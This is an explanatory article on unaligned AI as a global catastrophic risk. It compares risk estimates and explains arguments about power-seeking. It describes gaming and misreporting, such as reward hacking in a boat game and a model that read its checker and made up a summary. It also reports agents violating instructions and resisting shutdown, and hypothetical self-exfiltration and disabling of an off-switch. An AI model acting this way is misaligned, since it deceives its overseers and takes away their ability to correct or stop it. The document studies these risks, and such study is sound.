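# Unaligned AI as a global catastrophic risk and its links to other risks

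## What unaligned AI and global catastrophic risk mean

Unaligned AI is artificial intelligence that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Researchers who study these risks have counted unaligned AI among them since the early 2000s. They worry that a system with the wrong goals and far more ability than any person could do damage that nobody could stop or undo. No AI has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, so the case for concern rests on arguments and on experiments with weaker systems, and people who weigh the same evidence reach very different conclusions.

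### How large a catastrophe

Existential risk is a narrower term than global catastrophic risk. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) calls a risk existential if it threatens to end the intelligent life that began on Earth or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. Permanence matters more than the number of deaths. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from it. Everyone might also survive an existential catastrophe, for instance if a worldwide tyranny with no way out permanently destroyed humanity's prospects.

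The definition leaves unclear whether to judge a catastrophe by its eventual outcome or by the odds at the time. Suppose the tyranny does have a way out, but there is only a one in a hundred chance that anyone finds it. If the regime falls after three centuries, the loss was not permanent, so humanity escaped an existential catastrophe, judged by the outcome. But on the day the regime took power, humanity had lost nearly all the value it could expect from its future. Greaves discusses this choice in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, along with the question of which odds to use. Researchers have not settled on one answer.

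For catastrophes short of that, definitions usually count deaths or money, and their thresholds differ widely. The website for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection from Oxford, includes an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses but excludes one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The editors saw no need yet for an exact line in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, proven forecasters and the public, sets a much higher threshold. More than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period must be dead by its end, which with today's population means over 800 million deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, sets the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and also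 includes intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Threshold | Who uses it | Does a pandemic that kills 5% of humanity pass? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | MIT | Yes |
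| 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses (lower limit left open) | Future of Humanity Institute | Yes |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Forecasting Research Institute | No |
| Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | No |

A pandemic that killed 5% of humanity, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza on some estimates, would kill about 400 million people today. That is 400 times the number of deaths in the MIT definition, but half of what the 10% test requires. Financial thresholds also differ. An AI incident that causes $100 billion in damage is catastrophic under the MIT definition, but the Forecasting Research Institute puts it in a lower category, the "major harm event", for which 50 deaths are also enough.

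Death counts miss some outcomes. An AI takeover that killed nobody but left people permanently without influence would be an existential catastrophe even though it would fail the 10% test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment and recoverable catastrophe as separate endpoints. MIT FutureTech's severity scale puts a million deaths and a threat to humanity's existence in the same top class, so a high probability for that class doesn't show how much of the worry is about extinction.

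### What makes an AI system unaligned

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes misalignment as an AI system's tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms. Depending on the context, the humans in question may be developers, users, a particular community or society at large, so a system aligned with the company that built it can still be misaligned with everyone else.

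The standard simple example is a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of their rivals. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The reward was the game's own score, which goes up when the boat hits targets along the route and does not directly measure progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead the boat went round in circles and hit the same targets again and again, which scored well but did not achieve that aim. Google DeepMind (2020) points out that circling had become the best strategy under this reward.

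Instructions in ordinary language have the same weakness. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave language models a folder of tasks in which one file, meant to contain an article to summarize, was empty. They told the models in the prompt that code would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article was missing, read the checking code and made up a summary, a behavior researchers call specification gaming.

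Even when the instruction is right, a system can learn the wrong goal from good examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

Misalignment does not require malice or consciousness. In this literature, a "goal" is mostly shorthand for what a system's behaviour tends towards. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain a system. Misalignment alone does not amount to loss of control, since anyone could have switched off the misaligned boat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: the system has the ability to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use that ability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. The propensity can come from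 misalignment or from a person who deliberately tells a system to break free. Some researchers add that a capable system would tend to seek power whatever its goal, because resources and influence help achieve almost any goal.

### Misuse, accidents and competition

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, sorts harms from AI into misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural harms, according to who, if anyone, is the adversary. A blackout across a continent in which an AI system played a part could be any of the four. It is misuse if a hacker told the system to attack the grid and the system did so. It is a mistake if an AI agent running the grid overloaded a power line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. It is misalignment, which the plan defines as harm that the system knowingly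 causes against the developer's intent, if the agent had that information and overloaded the line anyway because its score rose with the power it delivered. It is a structural harm if every power company had trimmed its safety margins to keep up with rivals, so that no single firm or system could have prevented the collapse by behaving differently.

That scheme depends heavily on the word "knowingly". Shah and colleagues use it broadly enough to include a bias instilled by training, even if the system made nothing like a decision. Their category is still narrower than the one in the international report. The boat was misaligned by the report's wider definition, but it is doubtful that the boat "knew" anyone wanted it to finish the race.

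*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) attributes accidents more to organisations than to the technology. A laboratory with a weak safety culture might leak a dangerous model or suppress its staff's concerns, which the paper compares with the organisational failures behind Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The paper treats competition as a separate source of danger because it can push companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems even though none of them ends up better off.

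Real cases will often mix these categories. In one example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Vetting customers keeps out a would-be terrorist but does nothing about a misaligned model. Some remedies for one problem also worsen another. Training that makes a system follow its operator's wishes more faithfully also makes it more useful to an operator who wants to kill people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

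### Likelihood times consequence

Risk analysts usually calculate risk by multiplying probability by magnitude, which Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives as the general definition of risk. If an event has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. For example, if a town's river has flooded five times in a century, at a cost of $20 million each time, the town's expected loss is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million a year. The council can compare that with the price of a flood wall.

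For floods, *p* comes from the historical record, but unaligned AI has no such record because nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Humanity's long survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only ever look back on a past in which extinction did not happen. Baum draws attention to a chapter of the 2008 volume on this "observation selection effect".

Bostrom responds by treating probability as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. In this sense, a cave is unsafe if a visitor cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if it is empty. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since ruled that out, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because a decision has to rest on what people know at the time.

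A judgement of this kind can be wrong, and when the estimate is very small the possibility of error may outweigh the estimate itself. Let *A* mean that the analysis is sound and *X* that the catastrophe happens:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

A study might put the probability of *X* at one in a billion but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the true probability of *X* given such a flaw is one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the overall probability, about a thousand times the study's own figure. This is a good reason to distrust very low estimates of risk. It is less relevant to unaligned AI, for which many estimates are 1% or higher, because a flaw in the reasoning behind an estimate of 10% could just as well have made it too high.

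The consequence is also hard to assess. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could still have a future. Bostrom estimates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth a hundred million lives.

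With *L* that large, almost any *p* above zero yields an enormous product, so the calculation no longer helps distinguish serious dangers from far-fetched ones. It also assumes that value adds up across lives and that people not yet born count as much as the living. Bostrom states these assumptions openly, but they conflict with rival moral theories. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the multiplication by setting a threshold and asking only how likely the world is to cross it.

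### How AI joined the list

The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about machines beyond human control before extinction became a subject of study in its own right. Bostrom's 2002 paper gave that subject a vocabulary. Bostrom argued that trial and error, the usual way of learning to manage a danger, cannot work when the first error is final. The paper lists ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, which now looks dated, and "badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth, one place above an engineered virus. Bostrom's example of the latter is like the boat race on a larger scale. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. By 2013 Bostrom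 had widened the classification to four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a civilisation that matures in a hopelessly flawed form, and one that matures well but is later ruined.

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković in 2008, brought together specialists who had mostly worked apart. The Future of Humanity Institute gave two reasons for doing so. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere, and attention is scarce, so someone has to compare the risks. The book classifies AI as a risk from unintended consequences, separate from hostile acts. In Baum's summary, AI might eventually destroy humanity or, if "Friendly", protect it from every other risk on the list. Baum praised the editors for including a topic with so little institutional support, but regretted that the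 book had no chapter on structured methods for gathering expert opinion, which later work on AI risk would rely on heavily.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, brought the subject to general readers with *The Precipice* (2020). The book defines existential risks as those that threaten humanity's long-term potential, and gives unaligned AI the highest probability of the risks in its table.

The idea reached the front pages three years later, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists,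 and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the statement was meant to open up discussion of risks that people found hard to raise. The short wording helped attract so many signatories, but it also limits what their support shows. The statement gives no probability or mechanism, so a scientist who feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses could sign it alongside one who feared an AI system with its own aims.

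## How risk assessments rate unaligned AI

The signatories of the 2023 statement put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war without comparing the dangers. Researchers, governments and business groups have tried to compare them, but their results seem to conflict. Two estimates for the coming century rank unaligned AI at or near the top. A survey about the next two years ranks AI close to the bottom, and researchers who assessed it for the US government declined to give a probability. Much of this variation comes from differences in the questions the groups asked.

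### Estimates for the next hundred years

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), an early attempt to quantify and compare the gravest risks. Pamlin and Armstrong searched the academic literature for dangers that could end civilisation and compared the results with the priorities of leading organisations. They then took the list to two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with financial experts in London. They left out dangers that nobody can do anything about, such as a nearby gamma-ray burst.

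Pamlin and Armstrong judged each risk against two levels of severity. The higher level, "infinite impact", is the end of human life or a permanent collapse of civilisation into great suffering, which is close to Bostrom's existential catastrophe. The lower level, the "infinite threshold", is a shock big enough to start a chain of events that could lead to infinite impact. A pandemic that killed two billion people would be an example.

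Pamlin and Armstrong rate most risks as far less likely to end civilisation for good than to cross the lower bar. They put the chance of a nuclear war that crosses the lower bar at 5% over a century, but the chance of one that ends civilisation for good at only 0.005%. AI is the exception, with a range of 0–10% for both bars, because they thought an AI capable of causing a collapse would probably be capable of ending civilisation for good. They expect an extremely intelligent system to boost its own intelligence and gather resources whatever its goal. If that goal had no place for people, they argue, the system would build a world without them, so extinction would be more likely than a lesser disaster.

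A range that starts at zero leaves AI's rank unclear, since AI could rank first or last. Pamlin and Armstrong wrote that less was known about AI than about any other risk they assessed, and that the only existing estimates came from a small group, many of whom had "a passion for AI". They described their own numbers as placeholders. They wrote that data was hard to get because nobody could yet simulate even a simple version of the kind of AI they had in mind. Researchers can now experiment on capable general-purpose systems, so that part of their assessment is out of date.

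Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice*, published five years later, covers the same period but uses a single threshold, existential catastrophe. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Ord is a philosopher, and these figures are his own judgements after reading the evidence. For AI, he starts from the view, common among AI researchers at the time, that machines had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. An overall risk of 1 in 10 then implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if such machines are developed.

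| Risk over 100 years | Pamlin and Armstrong, lower bar | Pamlin and Armstrong, higher bar | Ord, existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Other pandemics | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |

For asteroids, probably the best understood of these risks, Ord's figure is close to the 2015 figure for the higher bar. For engineered pathogens and supervolcanoes, Ord's figures are more than 300 times larger than the 2015 ones. Ord warns that each of his numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. That gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. These ranges overlap, so either could be the larger risk, but both are well above nuclear war, which is at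 most 0.3% with the same margin.

The two sources' agreement on AI is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be. Armstrong and Ord both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the 2015 report thanks Ord for contributing.

### Assessments without a probability

In 2022 the US Congress required the government to assess global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues did this in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), working at a centre run for the Department of Homeland Security by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The report covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

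The geological record shows how often natural hazards occur. A supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years, so the chance of one in a 30-year period is about 0.2%. An asteroid around three kilometres across strikes about once every ten million years, so the chance over the same period is about three in a million. The probability of nuclear war is much harder to estimate, and estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

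Willis and colleagues give no range for AI. They call the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on how people decide to build and use these systems, and they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to draw on. Giving no range is different from rating the risk as low. They list human disempowerment among the possible consequences, and expect AI to amplify the dangers of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. One of their charts plots "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning misaligned AI with abilities as broad as a person's, separately from AI's effects on existing risks.

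This uncertainty limits what a government can plan. The researchers suggest stockpiling food and medicine for a nuclear war and developing treatments faster for a pandemic. For response and recovery after an AI catastrophe, they wrote "not applicable", because nobody knows what path the disaster would take or how it would end. Their suggestions for AI focus on measures to take before a catastrophe, including human oversight of decisions in high-risk fields, the ability to roll back a system that behaves badly, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist.

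The Global Challenges Foundation, which was behind the 2015 list, now describes the AI problem more narrowly. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. The last of these requires neither superintelligence nor a system with its own goals. For example, an officer who trusts a faulty warning from an AI system could start a war by mistake. The report presents these as five of the biggest risks rather than all of them, and it has no separate entry for natural pandemics either, so the lack of an entry for unaligned AI does not imply that the foundation now thinks it is unlikely.

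Two international scientific reviews deal only with AI, so they cannot rank it against nuclear war or disease. One of them, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel has members from more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats loss of control as one of many risks from general-purpose AI. In early 2026, the report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely the scenario was.

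The United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its scientific panel on 1 July and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. According to the news site Rudaw, the panel's 40 scientists and experts found a lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems and growing evidence of AI agents violating instructions. They wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will obey.

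A missing guarantee does not help anyone choose between a probability of 1% and one of 50%, though it is serious in engineering, where a builder has to show that a bridge will stand before anyone drives over it. Yoshua Bengio helps lead both reviews, as head of the *International AI Safety Report* and as co-chair of the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He also signed the 2023 extinction statement.

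### Rankings for the next few years

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveys more than a thousand experts and leaders for its *Global Risks Report*. Respondents rate the severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten. In the 2026 edition, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th on the two-year list and fifth on the ten-year list, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. Three environmental risks and misinformation ranked higher on the ten-year list.

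These rankings are hard to translate into a judgement about unaligned AI. The forum's category covers both intended and unintended consequences of AI, so it could include lost jobs and criminal misuse as well as a system that escapes control. A rank also gives no probability. AI could rise on such a list because people had become more worried about it or less worried about something else.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the full paper on MIT's survey of 272 experts, which divided AI into 24 separate risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts gave detailed ratings only for risks they knew about. 125 people said they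 had the relevant expertise for misalignment, which the survey called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Suppose an expert gave 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 25 to substantial, 15 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. The probability of catastrophe is then 10%, and the average severity is:

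$$0.20(1) + 0.30(2) + 0.25(3) + 0.15(4) + 0.10(5) = 2.65$$

If the same expert were certain that another risk would cause substantial harm and nothing worse, that risk would score 3. It would rank higher despite having no chance of causing a catastrophe.

The experts made these judgements for two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks. Here the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. In the second scenario, companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The experts gave every risk a lower probability of catastrophe in this scenario, but none below 5%.

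Misalignment was outside the top five risks, which were ranked by average severity. With precautions, its probability of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. False information ranked fifth, although its probability of catastrophe was lower, at 12.8%. Ranking by probability of catastrophe would put misalignment above false information, and would be more useful to readers concerned mainly with the worst outcomes. The published order is also fragile, since only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate first place from fifth.

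Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability of catastrophe by 2030, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the eighteen risks rated at 10% or more. If those risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. But one disaster could fall under several headings, and the same causes could drive many of the risks.

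| Assessment | Who made the judgement | Period | What counts as the AI risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Two authors, with a literature review and workshops | 100 years | Extremely intelligent AI | 0–10%, with the highest upper figure on the list |
| Ord | One philosopher | 100 years | Unaligned AI | About 1 in 10, the highest on the list |
| Willis and colleagues | RAND researchers | 30 years | AI in general, with unaligned AI plotted separately | "Deeply uncertain", no probability |
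| World Economic Forum | More than a thousand experts and leaders | 2 and 10 years | Any adverse outcome of AI | 30th, then 5th, of 33 |
| Global Challenges Foundation | The foundation's 2026 report | Present risks | AI in military decisions | One of five, unranked |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI risk experts | 5 years | 24 separate AI risks | Misalignment at about 17%, outside the top five by severity |
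| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | International scientific review | No single period | Loss of control, among other AI risks | Experts disagree widely |
| United Nations panel | 40 scientists and experts | Current evidence | AI in general | No guarantee that agents will obey |

### Why the ranks differ

Some of these results are compatible. Someone who accepts Ord's figure of 1 in 10 and spreads the risk evenly over the century would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.2% for the next two years and 1% for the next ten. If they thought the most dangerous systems were some way off, their two-year figure would be even lower. They could reasonably rank trade wars and armed conflict, which need no new technology, far above AI on the World Economic Forum's short-term list and still regard AI as the greatest danger of the century.

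The MIT panel's figure for five years is higher than Ord's for a hundred, and much of that gap comes from their different thresholds. Losses of $100 billion meet the MIT definition of catastrophe but fall far short of Ord's. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is lenient, and note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also suspect that their severity levels are not equivalent across types of harm, since a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

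A stricter threshold for catastrophe lowers the probability of almost any risk, but it can still raise AI's rank. In the 2015 report, AI's upper estimate is twice the estimate for nuclear war at the lower threshold and 2,000 times as large at the higher one. All of that change comes from the assumption that dangerous AI is close to all or nothing. Pamlin and Armstrong attributed this view to most experts, but they had no cases to check it against. The UN panel has since reported that some AI systems resisted attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw. These limited failures do not rule out a sudden, total one later, when systems are more capable, but they show that misalignment can cause lesser trouble first. That weakens the case for giving AI the same probability at both thresholds.

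The choice of experts can also affect the ratings. Specialists know the most about a risk, but people who already fear it are more likely to become specialists in it. Saeri and colleagues raise this problem about their own panel. Some members put themselves forward, and all of them rated the risks they worked on, where their concern may be greatest. The researchers cite earlier work in which domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They still chose specialists because superforecasters, despite their record of accuracy on other questions, may lack the technical knowledge to tell 24 AI risks apart. Volcanologists presumably have a similar bias, but they can check their estimates against past eruptions, while AI researchers have no past takeovers to check theirs against.

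A risk's ranking depends partly on how an assessment divides risks into categories. The World Economic Forum combines every bad consequence of AI, which gives respondents more reasons to rate it as severe. The MIT team spread concerns about misalignment over several categories. Its top-ranked category, dangerous capabilities, covers systems that could cause mass harm through deception, cyberattacks or copying themselves, whether a criminal directs them or they act on goals of their own. An expert who fears a misaligned system with these abilities could reasonably put that fear under either dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The probabilities for the two categories, 21.5% and about 17%, therefore overlap by an unknown amount. Adding them would count some disasters twice, but the figure for misalignment alone probably understates how much the panel worried about it.

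The list also mixes causes with harms. Competition between developers, which came second, does harm indirectly by making other failures more likely, including misalignment, so it is closer to what Ord calls a risk factor. The study's ranking can help a regulator decide where to intervene, but it is a poor guide to how much of the total danger comes from unaligned AI.

The assessors also disagree about what to do when evidence is thin. Ord gives a best guess, Pamlin and Armstrong give a wide range, and the RAND researchers give no number. These choices affect how readers rank the risk. A planner who used the bottom of the 2015 range of 0–10% would ignore AI, while one who used the 5% midpoint would rank it level with nuclear war on the lower bar, and one who used the top would rank it first. An official given no number may be tempted to treat the risk as zero, although RAND's description of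 the consequences does not support that.

If nobody knows how a disaster would unfold, it is hard to tell a useful precaution from a waste of money. Thin evidence is therefore a reason to choose precautions carefully, but a poor reason to assign a low probability. Willis and colleagues accordingly recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, and federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty elsewhere. That research may arrive too late. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) reports that the UN panel sees a growing dilemma for policymakers, who need solid evidence to regulate AI well while the technology changes faster than the evidence can accumulate.

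Assessments can also overrate a speculative danger because no data exist to lower the estimate. In 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong gave nanotechnology a 0.8% chance of crossing their lower threshold within a century, 400 times their figure for supervolcanoes. Bostrom had put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his 2002 list. The foundation's five risks in 2026 do not include it. AI is different because it has advanced rapidly since those early lists, while the atomic-scale factories feared at the time have not appeared. Still, the example is a reason to revise such estimates as evidence arrives.

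### Whether high ranks draw attention from present harms

Some AI researchers object to these comparisons altogether. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that talk of hypothetical future minds diverts attention from harm that companies already do with AI, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. On this view, a high rank for unaligned AI does damage even if the assessors are sincere, because it can draw legislators' limited time and funders' limited money away from those existing harms. It can also help a company present itself as a responsible guardian against a distant superintelligence while it avoids questions about the product it sells today.

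Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already hurt people daily. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether concern about catastrophe reduces concern about such harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate problems or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

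The experiments are good evidence about public opinion after a short exposure to headlines. They are weaker evidence about budgets, where a grant for one project can mean no grant for another, and they did not measure what legislators do with their time. The MIT results suggest that concern about unaligned AI has not crowded out specialists' other concerns. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

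People who favour work on both also point out that the remedies overlap. The same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards in the model itself could reduce several risks at once. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft makes it harder for criminals to remove its safeguards against any of these uses. This reply works less well for unemployment or the concentration of wealth. The researchers say that a developer's safety team cannot solve those problems, which call for competition policy and protections for workers. A government that spent its whole AI budget on preventing loss of control would not address them, so the objection is strongest against using a single ranking to allocate all the money.

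## Why advanced AI might escape human control

High risk ratings for unaligned AI rest on an argument about future systems. In this argument, a company trains a system that passes its tests but has learned a slightly different goal from the intended one. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would help the system achieve that goal, so it tries to gain them once it has a good chance of succeeding. The company deploys the system early because rivals are close behind, and AI research is moving so fast that people have little time to find and correct the fault. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument from power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. Critics dispute every step, and estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty, depending on which steps people accept.

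### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well by some measure. They do not write its goals directly, but hope that whatever drives the behaviour matches their intentions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an analysis for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes two ways this approach can fail.

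The measure can reward the wrong thing, as the game score did in the boat race. In another experiment, people rated how well a robot hand grasped an object, and the system learned to move the hand so that it only appeared to them to grasp it. Anyone could spot that trick by looking from another angle, but such tricks are harder to spot when a system's work is too complicated for its raters to follow.

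A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its performance is measured correctly, like the agent that went to the coin's old spot. The error doesn't show up in the scores. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a program that heads for arrows scores as well as one that looks for exits. Carlsmith compares this with human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about sex, status and comfort, and who use birth control.

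It is unclear how often training will go wrong in this way. A substitute goal is often simpler to learn than the real one, and it may give faster feedback. For example, a player of the video game Montezuma's Revenge needs a long run of correct moves to finish a level, so programs learn better with an extra reward for seeing things they could not predict. But once systems are sophisticated enough to understand a task, those that aim at the task itself may do it best.

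The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these examples are strong evidence about advanced systems, because most involve very simple programs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence is told to cure cancer quickly, so it gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already far from the best available, whether it would do this. It refused, and replied that its purpose would be to save lives without causing needless harm.

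That exchange is good evidence against the old idea that a machine would follow orders so literally that disaster resulted, but weaker evidence about what goals a system would have. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand very well what people want, and thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it. Thorstad raises a stronger objection, about the degree of misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. The argument works only if a system gives human control so little weight that it would sacrifice that control for something else, and Thorstad finds no existing example of a learned goal that comes close.

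### Why almost any goal favours power

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some intermediate goals help achieve nearly any final goal. A system is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and acquires better technology and more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The argument does not assume a survival instinct or a love of power. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of programs played hide and seek. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but the hiders learned to seize ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them.

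A fault in an AI system would be harder to correct if the system also sought power, because engineers would have to overcome its opposition. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that is meant to supply electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. This would be harmful, but engineers could repair it. The system would be seeking power if it also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers' attempts to take it off the grid.

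*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 online exchange in which Russell illustrated the point with a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, everything else is worth 0, and there is a probability *p* that a person switches the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the person first, its expected value is 1, so disabling the person is the better plan for any *p* above 0.

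Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that nobody competent would build such a robot and that designers would add a penalty for harming people. With a penalty of *c*, the robot can expect 1 − *c* from disabling the person, so it would do this only if *p* is greater than *c*, and a large enough *c* rules it out. LeCun added that people could amend the objective when problems appeared, and that a specialised guardian AI would defeat a rogue one of similar power. The robot would also lose its reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee.

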